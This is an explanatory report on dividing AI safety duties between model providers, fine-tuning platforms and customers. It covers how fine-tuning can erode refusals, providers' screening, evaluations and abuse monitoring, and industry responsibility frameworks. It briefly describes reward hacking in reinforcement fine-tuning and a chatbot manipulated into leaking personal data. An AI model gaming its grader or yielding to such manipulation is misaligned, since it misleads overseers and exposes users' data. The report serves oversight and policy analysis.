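# Dividing Safety Duties Between AI Model Providers and the Customers Who Fine-Tune Their Models

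## What a fine-tuning service does and who controls each step

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Companies fine-tune a general model for a narrow job, such as answering customers in a bank's house style or sorting medical notes under one hospital's codes. Most lack the hardware and staff to do this alone, so they rent a fine-tuning service, a hosted product that trains a model on a customer's data and usually also runs the resulting model.

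The model provider is the company that trained the base model, which is the model before the customer fine-tunes it. The platform is the company that runs the fine-tuning service, and it may also be the model provider. The customer supplies the training data and uses the fine-tuned model, often in a product whose end users don't know the model was fine-tuned.

Training on a customer's data can weaken the safeguards the provider built into the model, even when the data are harmless and nobody intends it. The platform can inspect the model, which the customer usually cannot do, but it knows little about what the customer's product is for. It is still unsettled who should prevent, detect and answer for these losses.

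### How the training works

The most common method is supervised fine-tuning. The customer writes example requests, each with the answer it wants, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable. Specifically, the model assigns a probability p to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers the sum of −log p over the tokens of the example answers. Google Cloud says a typical dataset has hundreds to thousands of examples. OpenAI accepts as few as ten and suggests starting with fifty. Preference tuning, a variant, uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same request.

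In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program or a second model that scores the answers of the model being trained. That model generates several answers to each request, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a sample job from Microsoft (2026), the request is for the capital of France and the grader checks whether the output equals "Paris". Real graders are more elaborate. On Google's service, for example, a customer can combine up to sixteen weighted scoring functions.

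The customer controls training here mainly through the grader, and a crude grader does damage. Microsoft warns of reward hacking, in which scores rise while the visible quality of the answers falls. One remedy it suggests is to give partial credit for several qualities, including safety. The customer decides whether to follow that advice. If the grader gives no credit for sensible refusals, the score does nothing to preserve them.

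Both methods can change every weight in the model, but most hosted jobs use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The model multiplies by W + BA instead of W, where W is a large matrix of original weights and B and A are two thin matrices that form the adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 (B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high) holds about 131,000, under one per cent of that. The platform can store thousands of adapters and load each one onto a single shared base model, which is a large part of why fine-tuning became affordable.

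Safety training is the provider's own training that teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests. It uses much the same techniques that providers sell to customers: example answers, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement against a score. Its effects are therefore stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of tax law, and there is no separate refusal module that a service could lock before the customer's training begins. LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged, but the model computes with W + BA, and a small BA can change refusals as readily as tone. The most important case for ordinary customers is benign fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning with no harmful data and no intent to weaken safeguards.

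### One job from upload to retirement

A fine-tuning job starts with a data file with one example per line. The customer alone decides what goes into it and knows where the examples came from. Often they come from the customer's own records. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes how customers can train on stored logs of earlier requests to a model, so end users' conversations can become training material. Once the customer uploads the file, the platform holds a copy and can read every line.

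The platform runs data screening, an automatic check of the training examples before training starts, and sets the criteria for it. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it ran customers' files through its moderation system and a GPT-4-based filter to preserve the model's safety features, CIO Dive reported. A customer whose file is rejected can only change it and try again.

The customer picks the base model, the training method and a few settings, chiefly the number of epochs (complete passes over the data) and the learning rate, which governs how much each step changes the weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also lists adapter size, and recommends leaving all these settings at their defaults for a first job. When customers follow that advice, the platform in effect decides how strongly their data changes the model.

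A fine-tuning job can be very small. OpenAI's worked example trains a model on ten questions about the weather in American cities, with ten passes over the file and 1,700 tokens in total, and finishes in about fifteen minutes. Afterwards the customer sees measures of how closely the model fits the examples and can try out checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the model is closed, the customer never sees its weights.

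The next step is testing, which may be skipped. Some platforms require a pre-deployment evaluation, a test the fine-tuned model must pass before it can be used, and others do not. The documentation mostly describes tests that customers may run for their own purposes. OpenAI advises holding back part of the dataset and using it to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. Google offers an optional evaluation after the job, and its sample code scores fluency. Neither test includes harmful requests unless the customer adds them, so a model could do well on both and still have lost some of its refusals. The usual measure of that loss is the harmful response rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. OpenAI's customers also now need other evaluation tools, because OpenAI has set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted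 evaluation dashboard and directs them to a separate program, Promptfoo.

Deploying the tuned model takes almost no effort. OpenAI returns an identifier that the customer puts into its software in place of the base model's name, while Google places a tuned Gemini model on a live endpoint when the tuning job ends. The customer then writes the standing instructions, decides who may use the product, and can add guardrails, which are filters outside the model that check requests or answers while the model is in use. The platform can also add guardrails or decline to serve the model.

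While the model is in use, requests and answers pass through the platform's machines, so the platform can scan them for abuse. The platform generally cannot tell the customer's end users apart, but the customer can. On 11 November 2026, Google began letting resellers and shared applications attach an anonymous user identifier to each Gemini request, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. If the customer chooses to send the identifier, Google can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the customer's entire project.

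Customers have little control over when a fine-tuned model is retired. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. An adapter works only with the base model weights it was trained with, so the customer cannot move it to the successor. The customer must fine-tune a new base model that has had different safety training, and what it learned from testing the old version no longer applies.

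### Three ways to host the same job

How much anyone besides the customer can see or stop depends on where the fine-tuning job runs. The account above applies when a platform sits between the model provider and the customer, and its operator can see each step clearly.

| | Model provider runs everything | Cloud platform hosts another company's model | Customer trains downloadable weights on its own machines |
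|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the training examples | Customer and provider | Customer and platform | Customer |
| Who can block a job or a deployment | Provider | Platform | Nobody but the customer |
| Who holds the fine-tuned weights | Provider | Platform, or the customer if the weights are open | Customer |
| Who can watch live requests | Customer and provider | Customer and platform | Customer |
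| Who can withdraw the base model | Provider | Platform, or the provider through its contract | Nobody, once downloaded |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, Google's tuning of Gemini and Amazon's tuning of its Nova models are the clearest examples of the left-hand column. In each case, one company did the original safety training, runs the customer's fine-tuning and serves the resulting model. This is the only arrangement in which a single party could compare the model before and after fine-tuning with full knowledge of how its safeguards were trained.

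When a cloud platform runs the fine-tuning, knowledge of the safeguards and access to the training data are split between companies. Amazon announced in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) that it offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and of Qwen, a Chinese model family. It also promises that customers' data will stay inside its own environment during the process. This is good for confidentiality, but it means that the companies that did the safety training can't see the examples that may be undoing it, while Amazon can see them but did not design the safeguards.

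Model providers have even less control over models with open weights, which anyone may download. A customer with its own hardware can train one without any outside party seeing the data, the settings or the result. The provider's only remaining influence is through the licence and whatever resilience it managed to train into the model. Some hosted services come close to this. Under Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, Google runs the training but delivers the finished weights to the customer's storage, and the customer may run them elsewhere. Google can check the model during training, but its monitoring and guardrails no longer apply if the customer moves the model elsewhere.

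### The cloud industry's way of dividing duties

The shared responsibility model settled a similar question about security in cloud computing. It is a published table that lists which security duties belong to a cloud provider and which belong to its customer. In the best-known wording, from Amazon Web Services, Amazon is responsible for "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for "security in the cloud", which covers what the customer puts there and how they configure it.

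The division of duties between provider and customer depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine (infrastructure as a service) has to patch the operating system and configure the firewall itself. If it rents a managed environment for its own code (platform as a service), the provider maintains the operating system and the customer is responsible for the code and its settings. With finished software, such as hosted email, the customer is responsible for little beyond its data, its user accounts and who gets access.

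The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends that small businesses choose services that are as close to finished as possible, because providers typically have more knowledge and resources. It adds that some duties always stay with the customer and that a customer cannot outsource the risk of losing its data. It also acknowledges a weakness of such tables, which is that responsibilities often overlap and gaps open when the two sides are unclear about who does what. It gives the example of a deleted file that each side might have assumed the other had backed up.

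A fine-tuning service looks most like the middle case. The platform supplies the training system and the customer supplies the data, so applying the cloud division directly would make each responsible for what it supplies. But a benign job can weaken safeguards even when the training system works perfectly and the data contain nothing objectionable. The nearest cloud term is misconfiguration, a setting within the customer's control that leaves a system exposed although the platform works as designed. An example is a storage bucket, the cloud's basic container for files, that its owner has left open to the public. Anyone with access to the account can look up the setting, see that it is wrong and correct it, and an automatic scanner can do the same for thousands of buckets overnight.

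A fine-tuned model's configuration does not show how the model will behave. The epochs and learning rate are on record, but nobody can deduce from them whether the model will still refuse to help with a fraud. Somebody has to send the model requests and judge its answers, and the result holds only for requests like the ones they sent.

Blame is also harder to assign. If a cloud storage bucket is left open to the public, its owner chose that setting, and a log entry usually proves it. When a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer, the provider's safety training, the platform's default settings and the customer's examples have all shaped the same set of weights. Running the same request on the base model can show whether the fault existed before fine-tuning, but not whether a more robust base model would have stayed safe after training on the same data. A customer would want to know that before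 accepting the blame.

One cloud practice, making services secure by default, carries over fairly well to fine-tuning. The Australian centre asks for services that are safe to use with little or no setup, include protections in the basic price, and warn customers who change a default in a risky way. A fine-tuning service could follow this practice by running data screening and a safety evaluation on every job unless the customer switches them off.

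### The market in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, the best-known one. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous sixty days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI gave its reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that call for fine-tuning. The passages Sawers quotes do not mention safety.

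Existing fine-tuned models work only until the provider shuts down their base models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports six fine-tuned entries on that day's shutdown list, including versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer that fine-tunes one of those four on the last permitted day can use the result for about a week.

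Some of the same models last longer at Microsoft, which sells access to them through its Foundry platform. In a February 2026 post on its Foundry blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft promised existing customers that they could train those two models until at least the end of September and use the results until 31 March 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, training was to stop when Microsoft retired the base model, and fine-tuned versions were to run for another year. As of June, Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for the GPT-4.1 family. On that timetable, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would stop running at OpenAI in January 2027 and at Microsoft in October 2027, so how long a customer can use a fine-tuned model depends on the platform as well as on the company that built the model. Microsoft also offers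 fine-tuning for open-weight models, including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b.

Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, ten days after Google released the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* covers two older models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google's list of open models for tuning includes its own Gemma family and versions of Qwen, Llama and GLM.

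Amazon offers fine-tuning through two services, Bedrock and SageMaker AI. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3, and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. SageMaker AI is aimed at teams that want more control. In March 2026, it added serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 open-weight models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model up to gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). In June, it added reinforcement learning for agents, which work through a task over many steps (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI launches multi-turn reinforcement learning for AI agent model customization*, 2026).

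Most of the models on these lists have open weights, and the closed ones tend to be small or old. An organisation that wants to fine-tune a model in December 2026 and is not already an OpenAI customer will therefore probably use a cloud platform. The model will probably be one that another company trained for safety and that the organisation could instead download and train unobserved.

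## What fine-tuning services require and check today

Companies that run fine-tuning services set out their own duties and their customers' in product guides, retention tables and usage policies. These documents are good evidence of who has accepted which duty, but much weaker evidence that the checks work, because none of the companies discussed here gives error rates in them.

### Checks on the data and on the finished model

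OpenAI screens the training file before a fine-tuning job starts and tests the model when the job ends. The test covers 13 categories of harm, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists with short definitions. Most of the categories are familiar, such as violence, hate, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors, and "illicit" content, which the list illustrates with advice on how to shoplift. A few of the definitions are circular, such as the one for "advice", which is defined as advice that violates OpenAI's policies.

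OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance. If too many test examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment, however well it did in the other twelve. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of examples. The customer receives a message naming the failed categories and can look up the results for each one.

A fixed threshold shows whether a model is acceptable, but not how much fine-tuning has changed it. Suppose the limit in some category were 5 per cent and the base model failed 1 per cent of the examples. A fine-tuned model that failed 4 per cent would pass, even though it failed four times as often. Someone would have to compare both models' results on the same test to notice the increase, and OpenAI doesn't say it does this.

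If the model fails OpenAI's test, the customer has to repair it. OpenAI suggests adding training examples in the weak categories and recommends its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, as a source of ideas, linking to the May 2024 edition. A company that wants a model for sorting invoices could therefore have to write refusals about self-harm. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their use, but it sets no pass mark and doesn't ask to see the results. It is unclear whether OpenAI's test covers checkpoints, the copies of the model saved after each of the last three epochs. Customers can use these copies, but OpenAI describes the test as an assessment of "the resulting model".

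Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar pair of checks in more detail. Before training, Microsoft scans the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If any of this content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and the customer gets a message listing the categories detected. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model, as it does when testing its base models, and measures how often the answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. A model that exceeds the acceptable rate in any category cannot be deployed, and Microsoft tells the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job.

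That instruction makes sense only if the data are at fault, and they may not be in benign fine-tuning. The message includes no other remedy, such as training for fewer epochs or using a different base model.

Customers cannot change Microsoft's thresholds. Even a customer with custom settings for the filters that run while a model is in use has to pass the standard test. Microsoft doesn't charge for a training run that fails either check, so it bears the computing cost of the runs it rejects. It runs the tests in a private workspace in the customer's region, stores no training data for the purpose, and logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's data well, but it also means the service keeps no score that would show that a model barely passed or that a customer's third version did worse than its first.

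The page that describes these checks names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, which are old models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which by May 2026 covered the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and several open-weight models, confirms that safety evaluations continue. It says that a customer who pauses a job gets a usable checkpoint only after the evaluations are complete. But customers can pause only jobs on OpenAI's models, so this doesn't show whether fine-tuned Qwen or Llama models go through the same evaluations.

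The same guide gives the customer's own testing a low priority. Its steps for programmers list deploying the model sixth, using it seventh, and analysing it "for performance and fit" eighth, and Microsoft marks the eighth step as optional. Customers can also choose to have an OpenAI model deployed automatically as soon as training succeeds. Microsoft does offer a testing tool in which one GPT-4o model produces hostile requests for the customer's application and another labels the content for risk, from very low to high.

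Amazon documents much less checking of fine-tuning jobs on Bedrock. The clearest evidence of any is an error message in AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, which appears when automated tests flag material in a job as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. Amazon advises the customer to check that the dataset complies with Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists. The page lists no similar error for Amazon's own models or for Llama, Qwen or gpt-oss. So the one check it mentions enforces a model provider's contract, and it would have applied to only one model on Bedrock's July 2026 list, Claude 3 Haiku.

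Google puts a tuned Gemini model on a live endpoint when training ends, which leaves no obvious point for a safety test to block deployment. However, Google may run checks that its tuning guides don't describe.

Nscale, a cloud company that rents out computing for AI and offers hosted fine-tuning, is at the far end of the range. It publishes a cloud-style responsibility matrix. Nscale is responsible for the base model's weights and updates, the machines that train and serve models, and physical and network security. The customer is responsible for the content and quality of the training data, the configuration of the fine-tuning job, privacy, and legal compliance. Nscale says that it has "no visibility into the substance of these decisions" and cannot take responsibility for them. The training file has to pass through Nscale's machines, so this lack of visibility looks more like an operating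 choice than a technical limit. The matrix has no row for how the model behaves after fine-tuning and doesn't assign either side to test it.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

Checking a model in use means examining what customers and their end users write, and many customers have promised other people that nobody will do that.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, or for a milder arrangement that only keeps their content out of the abuse logs. Customers who choose either one become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for something similar if they handle highly confidential data or have no right to let Microsoft's staff read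 it, but warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

The conflict sharpened in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began requiring 30 days of data retention for it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons. Sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that discards each request after examining it will miss the pattern. Stolen customer credentials are also hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the requirement applies to a group of the company's most capable models wherever customers buy them, including through Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

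According to Anthropic, customers generally accepted that argument, but many still found the models difficult to use. Because another company would hold their data, they needed new contracts and had to notify their own clients. In regulated industries, rules also limit who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an AI company's reviewers are not among those allowed.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing. The content it processes stays in storage the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert, investigates it, and may share the content with OpenAI to contest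 a decision. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's retention rule.

Anthropic has since announced a design close to OpenAI's, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Amazon's documentation also covers it, because Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock. Activity data can stay in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. Flags go to the customer's staff, with no need for human review at Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for the programme, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. The rollout was to begin in autumn 2026, and eligible customers can have zero data retention in the meantime.

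Both designs leave detection with the model provider and give the customer most of the work of investigating. This split makes sense for stolen credentials, which the customer's security staff can trace, but less sense for a fine-tuned model. To tell whether a model no longer refuses some requests, someone must read its answers and compare them with the base model's, and a bank's security team has little practice at this. The model provider's staff do have that practice, but they would see only a category and a severity.

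These arrangements mostly do not cover fine-tuning. OpenAI's retention table lists fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero retention and for the version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI holds the data. OpenAI keeps logs of the jobs for 30 days and the associated data until the customer deletes it. A hospital could therefore have zero retention for its live requests while its training examples, perhaps drawn from the same conversations, remain on OpenAI's servers. In *Encryption of custom models*, AWS promises to use fine-tuning data only for the customer's own job, but this promise concerns use rather than storage.

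The closest monitoring also falls on models that customers mostly cannot fine-tune. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days (Anthropic gives 30 days as the minimum), and that its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic, and it exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from this retention. AWS has listed three models for reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, gpt-oss-20B, Nova 2 Lite and Qwen3 32B, and none of them is on the retention list.

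Amazon's checks on customised Nova models are lighter still. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, classifiers label requests and answers by type of harm and look for recurring problems, but no person reviews the content and the service doesn't store it.

This pattern is understandable, because retention is meant to catch people who use the strongest models for cyberattacks or weapons, and the models that customers can fine-tune are weaker. But if a safeguard in a customer-service model has gradually weakened without anyone noticing, that also shows up over many conversations, and nobody can review them unless they have been kept.

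### Who answers for the outputs

Amazon holds customers responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and for the content that comes out. AWS says that refusals on Bedrock come from each model provider's safety training, that provider's usage policy, and Amazon's own abuse detection. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety training, but the customer is still responsible for the model's output.

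OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) set out the customer's duties. A customer may not automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, credit, housing or employment without human review, or offer tailored advice that requires a licence without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. A customer that breaks the rules can lose access. The current version, which clarified the requirements for high-stakes uses, took effect on 20 November, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

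These policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it, which could conflict with OpenAI's advice to fine-tuning customers. A customer that evaluates its own fine-tuned model is presumably doing what OpenAI asked. But a careful customer would also send the same harmful requests to the base model for comparison, and an automated monitor could flag them as abuse. OpenAI describes such a monitor for GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI's enforcement currently concentrates on biology and chemistry, so most customers' tests would probably not trigger it, but a clear exemption for customers' own safety tests would remove the doubt.

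Like Google, OpenAI accepts anonymous identifiers for end users, so that it can block one person without blocking the whole organisation. It recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them, and it cannot currently unblock an identifier. The customer is responsible for stopping a blocked person from opening a new account.

Providers rarely vet customers, and those they do vet want something unusual. OpenAI reviews national security and law enforcement uses and, since 20 November, businesses that give third parties direct access to its models. A business that only builds an OpenAI model into its application does not need this approval. Microsoft and Amazon review customers who ask for less monitoring or retention. Within a customer's organisation, Microsoft also lets employees with the ordinary user role train a model but lets only owners deploy it. These reviews don't check whether customers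 are able to test a fine-tuned model, even though customers are advised to run their own evaluations.

In the table, a dash means that there is no evidence here either way.

| Service | Data screening | Pre-deployment evaluation | Can the customer change the thresholds? | Monitoring and data retention | Vetting of customers | Who answers for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 13 categories; a failure blocks deployment | No; OpenAI sets them in advance | Logs for up to 30 days by default; fine-tuning data until the customer deletes them | For reduced monitoring, national security uses and resale of model access | Customer must follow the usage policies |
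| Microsoft (OpenAI's models) | Yes, four categories | Simulated conversations; a failure blocks deployment | No | Abuse monitoring, which eligible customers can reduce; only the verdict of the safety test | For reduced monitoring | Customer must respond to notices of abuse |
| Amazon Bedrock | Automated test against Anthropic's terms | — | — | Automated detection; up to 30 days' storage for some models | For zero retention | Customer |
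| Google | — | Optional, for the customer's own purposes | — | At least 30 days for Anthropic's most capable models | — | — |
| Nscale | Customer is responsible for the data | Not in the matrix | — | Customer is responsible for retention and privacy | — | Customer is responsible for legal compliance |

### What strict checks cost customers

Customers of the two services with the most thorough checks have complained about those checks. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes running every training example through OpenAI's public moderation tool. The tool flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the file for containing "too many examples" that violated its policies. The developer asked whether OpenAI's fine-tuning check was stricter than the public tool or added up small risks across the file.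 Another customer reported the same problem.

*Fine-tuning blocked* reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in a training file, even when set to flag anything that scored above 0.001. The same file had trained GPT-3.5 without trouble, but jobs on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini failed. One likely explanation is that OpenAI still runs a second filter alongside its moderation system, as it did in 2023. If so, customers can't use the public tool to find out whether that filter will block a file.

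Results can also change from one month to the next. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini for the harmless task of turning questions about data into plans for analysing them, and the model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed too. Since the job was the same, the most likely cause is a change on OpenAI's side. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop the problem from recurring and suggested waiting a day or two before trying again.

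Sometimes the test itself breaks. *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* describes a customer's three jobs, on two base models, that finished training and then stopped because the evaluation hit an internal error on every attempt. Several customers with unrelated, harmless datasets had reported the same fault in February 2026. The customer could see a finished model in the log but didn't know whether it was usable. Withholding a model when the test breaks errs on the safe side, but the customer has to be able to tell whether the model failed the test or could not be tested.

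Some customers need harmful text in their training data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked Microsoft about a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Microsoft's screening had stopped the training job over violent examples that Ayala said were essential to the application. Her organisation already had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on deployed models, but that approval didn't cover the training checks, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement that customers cannot alter them. A rule without exceptions is simple to enforce, but here it blocked a use that may well have been protective, since a system for catching violent messages has to learn from violent messages.

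Forum posts like these show that such failures happen, but not how often, because customers whose jobs go through have no reason to post, and OpenAI and Microsoft don't publish how many jobs they reject. The posters are also judging their own files. The developer in the first thread says first that the moderation tool flagged none of the examples and elsewhere that it flagged hardly any, and no outsider has seen the data. Still, even a modest rate of wrongful rejection would matter, because a customer tired of unexplained refusals can download an open-weight model and train it with no checks.

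### What the documents leave unassigned

OpenAI and Microsoft each describe a test at the end of training, but neither says it tests the same model again later, for instance after tightening its standards. Microsoft deletes a deployment that has received no requests for 15 days, but the customer can redeploy the model at any time, and Microsoft's guide mentions no new evaluation when that happens.

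When a customer replaces a retired base model at OpenAI or Microsoft, the platform tests the new fine-tuning job like any other. The customer, however, may not repeat its own tests, even though AWS notes that refusals vary between versions of one model family. Repeating them takes time, and when Microsoft extended support for fine-tuned GPT-4o models, it acknowledged that some customers lacked the capacity to retrain and evaluate a replacement before the retirement date. Nobody has to show that the customer's evaluation took place.

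The standard categories also miss harms specific to a customer's field. They cover content that would be objectionable almost anywhere, so they would not catch a pharmacy's assistant that has stopped asking about other medicines, or a lender's model that has started to discourage some applicants. Only the customer knows enough to write tests for these harms, so OpenAI is right to advise customers to run their own evaluations. But it does not require them to do so. A customer that ignores the advice gets the same access as one that follows it, and end users cannot tell the two apart.

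Incident notices go mostly from platforms to customers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all describe how they warn a customer whose traffic looks abusive. Amazon emails its questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so a product can go offline because nobody read the email. None of the documents discussed here requires a customer to report that its fine-tuned model has begun giving harmful answers, or requires a platform to warn other customers who trained the same base model in a similar way. Nscale lists "incident response & notification" as a shared duty but doesn't say who must notify whom, or how soon.

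## What industry frameworks and laws assign to each side

Industry groups have published tables of responsibilities to close gaps like those in the fine-tuning services' documents, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules that depend on who changed a model and how much. They disagree on the basic question of whether a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes one of its makers.

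### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* has the most detailed of the industry tables. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its governing board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI's reason is that when an application depends on several vendors with separate contracts, nobody oversees the whole, and after an incident each vendor blames another.

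CoSAI illustrates the rule with an example in which an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the base model's susceptibility to such manipulation and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for isolating its tenants, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can access. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data properly.

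The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. CoSAI considers each layer under four operating models: a finished AI application, a managed AI platform, a managed platform for agents, and rented infrastructure. These operating models extend the cloud industry's three service types.

The platform layer has a row for fine-tuning, "Model Fine-tuning & Customization". It lists the model provider as "Accountable", the application developer as "Responsible", and everyone else, including the cloud platform, as "Support". In ordinary management usage, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. So if a hospital's software team fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models on Amazon Bedrock, Meta answers for the team's work, although it sees neither the data nor the finished model.

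Other parts of the framework give different answers.

| Part of CoSAI's framework | What it assigns |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning row | Model provider accountable, application developer responsible, platform in support |
| Finished AI application | Provider handles fine-tuning, if it offers any; customer selects training data |
| Managed AI platform | Customer makes "fine-tuning decisions", manages training data, evaluates the model and builds the application's safety systems; provider supplies computing and "basic guardrails" |
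| Rented infrastructure | Customer owns every layer and answers for the model's behaviour |
| List of evidence for the platform layer | Cloud platform and model provider both appear as the accountable party |

The fine-tuning row and the managed-platform table could be consistent if the customer decides whether and how to fine-tune, while the model provider answers for building a model that keeps its safeguards when customers do so. That division would be sensible, but CoSAI doesn't state it, and it fails on rented infrastructure, where the customer is accountable for all AI-specific safety. The contradiction in CoSAI's summary matrix is harder to resolve. For rented infrastructure, the matrix labels all five layers "Customer-owned" in the customer's rows and "Provider-managed" in the provider's. Under the legend, "Customer-owned" means the customer has full accountability, and "Provider-managed"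 means the provider owns and operates the layer. Both can't be true under a rule of one accountable party.

CoSAI's role definitions add to the confusion. Anyone who significantly modifies an existing model for distribution counts as a model provider, but CoSAI doesn't say how much modification is significant. An application developer uses models unmodified or with light customisation, such as writing better instructions. A customer that fine-tunes a model for its own product fits neither description well. If it counts as a model provider, the fine-tuning row makes it accountable, which agrees with the other tables, but the row then leaves out the company that did the safety training.

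A customer's duties can also depend on the product it rents. CoSAI gives Amazon Bedrock as an example of a managed platform and self-deployed models on Amazon SageMaker as an example of rented infrastructure. Fine-tuning the same open-weight model on the same examples would presumably cause about the same loss of safeguards on either service, but the customer would share accountability on Bedrock and carry it alone on SageMaker.

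More fundamentally, CoSAI's method depends on dividing a system into components. In the chatbot example, someone can inspect the input checks, access controls and tenant isolation separately, but a fine-tuned model's weights can't be split up like that. The work around fine-tuning can still be divided into screening the data, testing the finished model, comparing it with the base model and testing it again later. Applying CoSAI's own rule to each of these tasks would produce a more useful table than a single row for fine-tuning.

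CoSAI also lists the evidence each party should be able to show. A cloud platform should have, at minimum, an independent audit of its security controls, a summary of attempts to break in, and commitments on how fast it responds to incidents. A model provider's evidence includes model documentation, bias evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. A customer could collect all of this and still not know whether its fine-tuned model refuses the requests that the base model refused. CoSAI assigns no penalties and leaves liability and remedies to regulation and contracts. The framework is therefore mostly useful as a starting point for negotiation. A customer that cites its fine-tuning row can expect the vendor to cite the managed-platform table in response.

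### Other tables and standards

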